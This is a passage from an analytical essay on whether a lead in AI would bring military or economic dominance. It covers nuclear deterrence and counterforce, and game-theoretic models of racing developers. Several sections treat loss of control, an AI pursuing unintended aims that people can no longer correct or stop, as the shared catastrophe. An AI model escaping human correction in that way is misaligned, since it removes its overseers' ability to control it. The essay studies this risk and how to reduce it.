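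Ding's evidence comes from industrial revolutions that took decades, which gave followers time to adopt what others had invented. An intelligence explosion could happen inside a few companies' data centres before most businesses had changed anything. Wide adoption would then have little effect on who has the best AI, but it would still affect who has the largest economy, because producing most of the world's goods takes factories, mines and power stations. The leader would have to build these or persuade their owners to use its AI.

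## Whether an AI lead would give military dominance

AI could speed up weapons research and so make a country militarily stronger without first making it richer. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers inventing weapons, so that a century of military progress takes less than a decade. He expects robot factories to build these weapons, including billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would then give a country complete dominance, even over a rival with nuclear weapons.

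### The Gulf War as a model

Aschenbrenner's example of a gap in military technology is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, roughly matched the coalition in troops and tanks, and had plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, 292 coalition soldiers died and 31 coalition tanks were destroyed, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and over 3,000 tanks. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. That lead consisted of improvements such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better night sights, so AI would not have to invent anything miraculous to produce a similar result.

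How long an AI lead must be to give military dominance depends on how much AI speeds up weapons development. If a century of progress takes ten years, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. A lead of half a year, about the present gap between American and Chinese models, equals only five. For six months to equal 20 years, weapons development, including testing and production as well as research, would have to run at 40 times its normal pace.

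Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition left Saddam Hussein in power after freeing Kuwait. The Gulf War is good evidence that a side with better technology can destroy a large army while losing few of its own soldiers, but it doesn't show what would happen if the losing side could still destroy the winner's cities.

### How nuclear deterrence works

A state deters a nuclear attack if it has a second-strike capability, meaning that it can absorb the attack and still retaliate with a devastating strike. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon stresses that a nuclear-armed state can devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a country as small and poor as North Korea could not have held off a determined great power without a strong ally, but North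 Korea's nuclear weapons now make invading it too dangerous.

Economic size therefore matters less than it used to. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours that the combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries can rarely make North Korea do anything it strongly opposes. That gap is ten times the one Sytsma treated as extreme in his simulations of economic divergence.

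Nuclear weapons don't prevent all conflict. Fearon compares a war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

### What defeating a second strike requires

An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before they can be launched, cut the networks that carry the launch order, or shoot down whatever the rival fires back. AI could help with all three, though not equally.

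Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar hardly penetrates seawater, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could pick out faint traces by combining data from thousands of sensors, some of them on underwater drones. But covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and the other side could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

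One precedent for a temporary advantage is the American navy's record from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Even so, the navy could never be sure of destroying all of them. Suppose a state has eight submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 95% chance of sinking each. The attacker would sink all eight only 66% of the time, and by Winter-Levy's figure a single survivor could carry as many as 200 warheads.

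Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. These trucks are a more promising target for AI, which is already good at tasks like recognising a vehicle in millions of satellite images. An attacker that can narrow the search area also needs fewer warheads to destroy the trucks in it. The defender can respond by building decoys, covering roads with netting or moving the trucks under cloud cover.

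Missile defence has to track warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them within half an hour of launch. Aschenbrenner is encouraged by the defence of Israel against an Iranian attack, in which he says 99% of 300 missiles failed to get through. Intercontinental missiles are much faster, and each can release several warheads along with cheap decoys. Winter-Levy mentions an American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

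Even a defence with a 99% chance of stopping each warhead may not be enough. If 200 warheads survive a first strike, two will get through on average. The chance of stopping all 200 is about 13% (0.99 to the 200th power) if the interceptions are independent.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through, out of 200 | Chance of stopping all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Almost zero |
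| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

Real interceptions would not be independent, because the interceptors share sensors and software. At the extreme, a system might have a 99% chance of stopping all 200 warheads and a 1% chance of stopping none. It would also stop 99% of warheads on average. A government could not know which kind of system it had until it fought the war.

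The three methods also reinforce each other. If a first strike leaves only 20 warheads, a defence with a 99% chance of stopping each one has an 82% chance of stopping them all. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the general point that a first strike need not destroy everything if missile defence is truly effective.

Cyberattack is the most uncertain route. AI found many flaws in ordinary software in 2026, and nobody outside the governments concerned knows how many similar flaws their command networks contain. But the attacker would have to break into a well-guarded system, stay there undetected and rely on an attack it had never tried on the real target. The American command system has more than 150 parts, many of which duplicate each other. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) adds that the weapons themselves are not connected to any network and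 can work with technology from the 1950s.

Even if a cyberattack cut communications, it might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, nicknamed Dead Hand, to launch its missiles if its leaders were dead. A cyberattack would mainly delay retaliation while the attacker carried out the rest of the strike.

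The discussion so far concerns only one rival, but Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that an attacker who wanted a decisive strategic advantage would have to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at the same time.

Political judgment partly determines how close to perfect the attack has to be. Most academic specialists think that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the result would be so terrible that "winning" would mean little. But American policy has long rested on the view that there is a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. On that view, AI could give a country more leverage in a crisis well before it made a bloodless victory possible.

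### Fearon's case for deterrence, and the replies

Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence, even if it becomes far more intelligent than people. One of his reasons is that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. Thousands of machines and people would have to work correctly the first time, against an enemy trying to deceive them. An AI could run simulations, but these would rest on guesses about the enemy's secrets, so a leader would have no good way to check the AI's estimate of the probability of success.

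His other main reason is that threatened states would respond. They could do so without matching the leader's AI, by hiding more weapons, adding decoys, or choosing weapons that missile defences cannot stop. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. If AI made the oceans transparent, the great powers could even keep submarines in large lakes on their own territory.

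Fearon also criticizes arguments that assume AI will have whatever ability it needs to win. If AI could control the minds of enemy officers, for example, deterrence would fail, but so would nearly every other institution, and no policy would help much.

The most serious replies concern how long nuclear deterrence would last. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military equipment ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. The leader could then build sensors and interceptors on a scale unaffordable now, faster than its rivals could build countermeasures. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that existing arsenals would give a country without comparable AI more time, but that the country could not use that time well enough to save itself.

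Some countermeasures are slow. Construction of the US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take about ten years, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). Netting, decoys and faster trucks take much less time. So the dispute is largely about whether these quick measures can protect an arsenal until the slower ones are ready. They probably can if the leader has to fill the ocean with sensors or build thousands of interceptors, since rivals would see that happening.

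Software improvements are harder to detect. Winter-Levy acknowledges that a country might suddenly become much better at analysing the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, and its rivals might not know they needed to respond. Fearon's argument from countermeasures is weak in this case, but his argument about testing still applies. Even so, a leader whose AI had been right about everything else might trust its analysis here too, although one mistake would mean losing several cities.

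Even successful efforts to preserve deterrence carry risks. A country that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might let junior officers launch nuclear weapons, or build its own version of Dead Hand. Either would increase the risk of an accidental launch. Horowitz (2026) expects that the more confident states are in their second strike, the less likely they are to use AI in such dangerous ways. Rivals might also attack before the country leading in AI was ready.

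### What a leader could win without defeating deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which leaves it intact but lets a state subdue its adversaries in other ways. Weapons that could produce subnuclear dominance include new kinds of drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly disables a country's critical infrastructure.

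Goldstein and Salib argue that an AI lead could give a country a useful advantage in conventional war even if nuclear weapons still protect its rivals' homelands. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Ukraine mattered too little to the United States for a nuclear threat to be credible. The side with better conventional forces can usually expect to win such wars. If China won the AI race, the United States could probably still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea. The leading country might therefore start more wars without attacking any rival's homeland.

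Fearon accepts that AI could decide conflicts over less vital territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But he guesses that once several states have advanced AI, it will help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and weapons make them easier to find and hit. If so, the leading state's best opportunity would come before others caught up.

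### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested its first bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. If a lead in technology were enough for domination, a four-year lead in the most powerful weapon ever built should have brought the United States close to it.

The United States achieved far less with its nuclear monopoly. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, on terms that would have let it keep its bombs until the new system was working, and the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet Union kept its hold on Eastern Europe, and in 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. The Americans and their allies kept West Berlin by supplying it by air until the blockade ended, but the bomb won them no Soviet territory and did not stop the Soviet nuclear programme.

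One reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons is that it had only a handful of bombs at first and a few dozen by 1948. It would have had to deliver them by aircraft, and the Soviet army could have responded by invading Western Europe. The other reason, according to Winter-Levy, is that American leaders did not want to be the aggressor and did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack. Pimpale notes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that several senior officers did argue for a preventive war. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, objected that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

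Pimpale concludes that an advantage is not decisive if its holder would never use it. By that standard, the American nuclear monopoly was not decisive even before the Soviet Union caught up.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways, and they don't all favour the same side. Unlike a bomb, AI may help to build better versions of itself, so a lead in AI could grow over time, whereas the American nuclear lead ran out. Bombs could win a war only by killing enormous numbers of people, which is why Eisenhower recoiled. An AI that could disable an enemy's forces without mass killing would be much more tempting to use. Another government might also have fewer scruples than the American one had.

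The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1945, while China and Russia have them now. The American nuclear monopoly also lasted about eight times as long as today's lead in AI. Although the monopoly doesn't rule out a decisive AI lead, it shows that a government can have an overwhelming weapon and still lack the stockpile or the will to dominate with it.

### From design to fielded weapon

A brilliant weapon design is useless until someone has tested it, built it in quantity and trained people or machines to use it. Fearon notes that each stage involves thousands of small decisions, made by people who disagree and have information that others lack. AI could shorten some stages much more than others.

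| Stage | Without AI | AI speeds up design and testing | Robots also speed up production and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 years | 0.3 years | 0.3 years |
| Testing | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| Factories and production | 4 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| Training | 1 year | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| Total | 10 years | 6.3 years | 2.8 years |

Designing ten times as fast and testing twice as fast shortens the total time by only 37%. Most of the remaining delay is in factories, so AI that works only on computers cannot remove it. Simulations could replace some tests, but engineers still have to fly a missile to test it, and they may need time to see how a new material ages.

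These delays give the follower more time to see what is coming, steal the design or prepare a defence. They do not shorten the leader's head start by themselves, because a follower that goes through the same stages six months later also fields the weapon six months later. But a follower with more factories could be the first to have enough of the weapon.

Building enough weapons can take longer than the lead lasts. If each side builds 1,000 drones a month and the leader starts six months earlier, the leader will have 6,000 when the follower starts. But if an attack requires 20,000, the leader will take 20 months to build them, and by then the follower will have 14,000. If robot factories instead build more robot factories, so that the number of drones doubles every two months, the leader keeps an eightfold advantage for as long as this growth continues. Aschenbrenner's prediction of dominance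 through sheer numbers therefore depends on the kind of self-reproducing industry that Davidson described, which a lead in AI models alone would not provide.

Because software needs no new factories, the leader could use AI almost at once for cyberattacks, analysing intelligence, or controlling drones it already owns. Its advantage would probably appear first in these fields, although armed forces would still need time to test the software and decide how far to rely on it.

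### Company or government

Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, assumes in Perry World House's collection that private companies will continue to lead in AI and that governments will get their most advanced AI systems from these companies. If so, a company would own the first superhuman AI, at least legally.

A company with such a system would still lack most of what makes a military power, including an army, weapons factories and the legal right to use force. It also wouldn't have the secret records of rival submarines and missiles that an AI would need in order to locate them. And it would need protection from skilled government hackers. Brundage cites a RAND finding that the leading companies are years away from reliable defences against them. The company's own government can supply all of these things, and its nuclear weapons deter a foreign attack on the company's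 data centres.

The government needs the trained model, the chips to run it and the people who know how to improve it. It could seize the model and the chips by law or by force, but keeping the lead would be harder if the researchers refused to cooperate. Their refusal would matter less once AI did most of the research. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, predicts that AI will affect international security mainly by strengthening or threatening the basic functions of states, including deterrence.

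Secrecy would be a company's best chance of keeping the advantage for itself. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that work even when everyone knows about them, as nuclear weapons do, from those that work only while they are hidden. A state can get its way by threatening to use a known weapon. A laboratory that secretly built a swarm of armed drones could not threaten anyone without alerting the government, so it could gain from the drones only by using them. A private seizure of power is therefore most plausible if software alone is enough, or if people inside the government help.

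A company wants to sell its system widely, while its government may want to keep it from rivals and use it for weapons. In the same collection as Fearon, Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that China's leaders might doubt whether Washington could effectively control and use AGI that an American laboratory had built.

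## How competition changes developers' choices

A developer that believes it is building something dangerous may still hurry, because it expects a rival to build the same thing if it waits. Whether hurrying makes sense depends on what the winner gains, how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how these quantities combine to affect the decision.

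### A race between two players

Suppose two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to race or hold back. The prize is worth 100. They share it equally if both race or both hold back, but a player who races alone takes all of it. Racing can cause a disaster, such as an AI that escapes human control. The chance is 10% if one player races and 15% if both do. A disaster destroys the prize, and each player also loses an amount D.

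If both hold back, each gets 50. With D = 100, a lone racer has a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 100, so its expected payoff is 80. The other player gets no prize and faces the same 10% chance of losing 100, so its expected payoff is −10. If both race, each has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 50 − 0.15 × 100 = 27.5.

| What the players do | D = 100 | D = 600 | D = 1,000 | D = 100, lone racer takes only 60 |
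|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| You race, your rival holds back | 80 | 30 | −10 | 44 |
| You hold back, your rival races | −10 | −60 | −100 | 26 |
| Both race | 27.5 | −47.5 | −107.5 | 27.5 |

The first two rows show your best reply to a rival who holds back, and the last two show your best reply to a rival who races. When D = 100, racing is better in both cases. Both players therefore race and get 27.5 each, although they would get 50 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't solve it because each player gains by breaking them.

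When D = 600, holding back is better if your rival holds back (50 against 30), and racing is better if your rival races (−47.5 against −60). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each chase a hare for fear that the other will. Mutual restraint is stable if the players trust each other enough. At D = 600, holding back is better if you think your rival is more than about 38% likely to do the same. At D = 450, you would need to be 80% sure.

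The dilemma becomes a stag hunt at D = 400. At D = 850, holding back becomes best whatever the rival does, and it is still best at D = 1,000.

In the last column, D is again 100, but a lone racer takes only 60 of the prize and the other player gets 40. Racing alone is now worth 44, less than the 50 from mutual restraint, so the dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If a lone racer could take only 55, holding back would be best whatever the rival did. The technology is as dangerous as in the first column, where the players race because they believe the first to finish gets everything. The doubts about whether an AI lead would bring economic or military dominance therefore also weaken the case for racing.

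Players who agree about the prize can still disagree about which game they are in if they estimate the risk differently. If the chance of disaster were 30% with one racer and 40% with two, D = 100 would already make the game a stag hunt. Supporters of racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents their view in this form and then disputes it, arguing that supporters may overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

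### RAND's model of two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a simple formula for distinguishing the two games. In its model, two countries each either develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by diverting resources from reducing risks. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B, because it can adopt the technology later. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a probability x of being first, where x is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c.

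A country that accelerates while its rival does not raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller than c, mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. For example, with A = 100, B = 0 and x = 0.2, the gain is 30. If the country that came second could get 60 from adopting AGI later, the gain would fall to 12, and a much smaller danger would make restraint stable.

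In this model, a country whose rival is racing never does best by holding back, because the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the risk, as it does in the example above.

They also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives. Suppose that when it arrives, a country that accelerated alone gets a gain of 30 and a shared loss of 20, for a net gain of 10. If the chance of arrival is 10% a round, restraint is stable only if normal development gives a country at least 1.1 more than accelerating in each round without AGI. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 10. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer, unless the countries also come to see AGI as more dangerous or less decisive.

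The model assumes that both countries have the same information and judge the benefits and risks the same way. Real governments may disagree about which game they are playing, and one that sees a prisoner's dilemma will race even if its rival sees a stag hunt. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

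### Skill, safety and what rivals know

Developers can also choose how carefully to race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of this choice in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing.

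The model also includes enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing to a rival. It ranges from none, where a team values a rival's safe success as much as its own, to complete, where a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams with complete enmity could each have any skill between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own skill or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. At that level, cutting safety slightly further would raise a team's chance of winning by the same proportion as it lowered its chance of avoiding disaster if it won. The risk of disaster is therefore 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2 and the risk is 80%, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less reason to protect the value of winning.

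If the enmity between the two teams were half as great, they would choose full safety and the risk would disappear. The same would happen if the possible gap between their skills were twice as large, because the outcome would then depend more on skill and less on cutting precautions.

Now suppose both teams know that one has a skill of 0.7 and the other 0.5. The weaker team can win only by taking fewer precautions, and with complete enmity it is willing to give up all of them. To stay ahead, the leader must then cut its own safety level to 0.2, which equals its lead in skill. Two teams with randomly drawn skills are a third apart on average, so average safety falls to 0.33 and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The extra information has made the race more dangerous, an effect that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes as an information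 hazard.

In the model, narrow leads are the most dangerous, which is worrying because the leading American companies are only weeks or a few months apart. If enmity were halved, the leader with a lead of 0.2 could choose a safety level of 0.4, so even close rivals can be safer if they would accept each other's success.

### Firms that can respond to each other

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams choose once and cannot react. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead model two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. A disaster can happen only when the best AI exceeds what safety research can handle. It could then happen at any moment, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

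If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, pacing (advancing only as fast as safety research does) is stable, but permanent racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may do either, as in a stag hunt.

The thresholds depend on profits. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. Pacing becomes possible once the risk of racing exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), because when both firms race, each one's progress offsets part of the other's gain, leaving only α − β. Permanent racing stops being stable once the risk exceeds (1 − g)α, because a firm that slows down alone loses α on each unit of progress it forgoes, while its rival advances anyway. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

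In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples between the thresholds, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only about 1.5% less than it would by racing. That loss is enough to keep the leader racing, though it would do better by slowing down if it expected its rival to do the same.

In this model, pacing means that the leader slows down or stops until the follower has caught up, and then both advance at the speed of safety research. The leader won't do this if AI is already far ahead of safety research, because the wait would be too long and existing systems would remain dangerous during the pause. So firms are more likely to start pacing before the gap between AI and safety research becomes large.

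Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's new model only when the rival deploys it. At intermediate levels of risk, these firms keep pacing only if the delay before deployment is short. Otherwise, a firm can build a large lead in secret before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when firms cannot reliably observe whether a rival has stopped, each may carry on while it waits for the other to stop first.

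The two models' results on whether information is dangerous seem to conflict because developers can use information differently in each. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams can use it only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can use it to detect a broken promise and respond by racing. Information about rivals is therefore most likely to help when developers have some understanding that they will hold back, and most likely to harm when they have none.

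### How much the contest adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. The model begins when AI can do all the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule on how much of their compute goes into making AI more capable, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

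The laboratories go faster than the common rule because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates, while its rivals bear the rest. Each also wants a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Being a year ahead of two equal rivals raises a laboratory's chance of winning from 33% to 55%, so the contest is far from winner-takes-all.

Removing the contest alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. The contest's share is much smaller if Gan first makes each laboratory count all the danger its own research adds. That step lowers the risk from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for the remaining 39% of the reduction. The order matters because the contest and the laboratories' failure to count that danger make each other worse. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

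The 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18 months behind these results come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and nobody has measured either. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's share is 69% when Gan removes the contest first, 20% when he removes it second, and 44% on average. Gan also assumes that competing laboratories put half their compute into this research and sets the strength of the contest so that they do, which partly explains the contest's large share.

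Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5% to 10%, though these are not directly comparable because they don't assume development at full speed. If the full-speed risk were below about 12%, no contest of the kind Gan describes would make the laboratories choose the research share he assumes.

The 69-month figure also depends on Gan's assumption that compute keeps doubling every six months. Under the common rule, laboratories put only 0.06% of their compute into making AI more capable, but they still finish because they end up with nearly 2,900 times as much compute. In reality, companies whose models barely improved might struggle to pay for that growth. If a common rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, laboratories under the best such rule would finish in 30 months, with a 47% chance of catastrophe.

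More competitors make the outcome worse in this model too. Two laboratories take about 28 months and have a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four take less than 15 months and have an 81% chance.

### Whether a worse disaster deters

In the two-player example, the threat of a bad enough disaster stops the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this doesn't hold when the disaster would hit everyone and the winner takes all. Suppose your rival is certain to race, the chance of disaster is 15% whatever you do, and D is your loss if it happens. Racing is then worth 42.5 − 0.15D to you, and holding back is worth −0.15D. Racing is better by 42.5 whether D is 100 or a million, because your expected loss from disaster is the same either way.

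Tan's "suicide region" is the set of conditions under which players deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by doing so. This region grows as the disaster gets worse, because the same race then has a lower expected payoff, not because the players become more willing to race.

Tan's argument holds only if a player's restraint leaves the risk unchanged. In the earlier example, a second racer raises the risk from 10% to 15%, so D does not cancel out, and a player holds back once D exceeds 850. Tan's assumption fits the last moments of a race, when a rival is about to deploy an unsafe system anyway. It fits less well when the leader has time to spare, because the leader's restraint could slow the whole race and leave more time for safety research.

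Tan proposes making developers liable for disasters or having the winner share the prize. The last column of the table shows how sharing works. Liability is more difficult because nobody could collect damages if humanity were destroyed. Tan accepts this but argues that liability would still deter careless deployment, because a developer cannot know in advance whether a failure would be survivable.

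Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from a similar assumption about the prize and reach the opposite conclusion. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and want above all to survive. They argue that such a large advantage would also make the possible disasters worse. A rival that foresaw it might attack before the system was finished. A developer that finished the system but lost control of it would face something able to defeat a superpower's army. Even a controlled system could end democracy at home.

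Katzke and Futerman therefore see the race as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, and think states could escape it if they could verify each other's restraint. Their main disagreement with Tan is over whether the rival will race, which Tan takes as given and they think depends on what the rival expects others to do. Their argument shows that D should rise with the prize, but not that it rises enough to end the prisoner's dilemma, which in the two-player example requires D to be more than four times the prize. They also take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

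Roussel and colleagues examine when self-interest alone could lead two states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. One state is ahead, and each can either pause or race, with racing carrying a 15% risk of catastrophe. Four situations are possible. Both states may pause because the danger outweighs any gain, or both may race because they fear losing more than catastrophe. They may also be in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause if the other pauses but to race if the other races. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its only chance of winning.

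The states are most likely to race each other when they are nearly level, since a short sprint can then change who wins. Pausing becomes easier if winning brings a smaller advantage or if the states are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence. The assumed 15% risk is higher than most researchers' median estimate for human extinction because it also covers outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control.

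Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see AI as dangerous. They cite open letters and polls, including a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is good evidence of public concern, but little evidence of how leaders would weigh the danger against falling behind a rival.

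### Loss of control as the shared cost

All these models apply only if a disaster would harm the winner as well as the losers. Loss of control fits this description better than most other dangers of AI. In a loss of control, an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend, and people can no longer correct or stop it. A state that uses AI in an attack hopes to gain from it, but an AI outside anyone's control might have no reason to spare the country that built it.

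Competition raises this risk because a developer that tests a system for three more months, or releases it in stages, gives its rivals time to gain ground. Gan separates the danger of having a capable system in use, which adds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Racing shortens exposure to the first danger but leaves less time to learn how to make each new system safe.

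Slowing down therefore helps only if people use the time well. Gan assumes that a year of safety research cuts all later danger by nearly two thirds. If the research achieved nothing, slowing down would only prolong exposure to the danger, and even his common rule would not slow the laboratories. Abraham and colleagues also allow that speed and risk might be unrelated. The most important unknown in these models is probably how much an extra month improves safety.

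In 2026, incidents of unpredictable AI behaviour led Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to endorse some form of slowdown. These incidents gave developers some direct evidence about the danger. Roussel and colleagues expect such incidents to make restraint more attractive by making loss of control seem worse. Tan predicts that "warning shots", disasters that humanity survives, will not deter developers, because the winner still takes all. The companies' endorsements only weakly support Roussel and colleagues' view, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a slowdown that bound its rivals, and would still race if the slowdown didn't bind them.

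### Language models in a race game

Experiments could show whether players respond to risk as the models predict. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play AI companies. In the two-player version, each company chooses safe or unsafe development in every round. Safe development moves it forward one step, while unsafe development moves it one and a half steps and earns more immediately. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the company in front wins 100. The winner may then lose everything it has earned. The chance of this grows with its share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version.

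In theory, companies should always choose unsafe development when the maximum is 10%. At 60%, they should start unsafely and then copy their rival, and at 90% they should start safely and then copy their rival. The language models did not share a strategy. Two models that chose unsafe development about equally often could react quite differently to a rival's last move or to falling behind.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. A model could recall the rules and still lose track of the race or miscalculate what it stood to gain. Some choices changed when Pham and colleagues presented the same game in a different form. They call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and instructions they tested.

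In an earlier study of people playing the two-player game, Domingos and Han found no clear difference in behaviour between the two higher levels of risk. People's unsafe choices were linked more closely to what the rival had just done, who was ahead and how they had started. This suggests that a higher risk may not restrain players as reliably as the equations imply. But only the winner of this game can suffer the setback, and the loser keeps its earnings, so neither study tests how people or AI systems behave when one player's recklessness can ruin everyone.

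### What companies have promised

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

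We can't tell from this support which game the companies are playing. Players in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, so they can sincerely call for it. But if a company believes its rivals are holding back, it gains by secretly speeding up in a prisoner's dilemma, while in a stag hunt it does better by holding back too.

Restraint by one company reduces the danger much less than a rule that binds them all. In Gan's model of three identical laboratories, when one cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% of their compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound all three. A company that pauses training alone can therefore reduce the danger modestly, but it gives up part of its lead. It might still want to pause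 if its own system was the most dangerous one, a case the model leaves out because its laboratories are identical.

A developer can hold back a release without slowing development. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos kept a dangerous tool away from attackers, but withholding a system can also make it harder for rivals to judge its developer's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such delays make pacing more fragile. Companies could avoid this by telling one another, or an inspector they all trust, what their unreleased systems can do.

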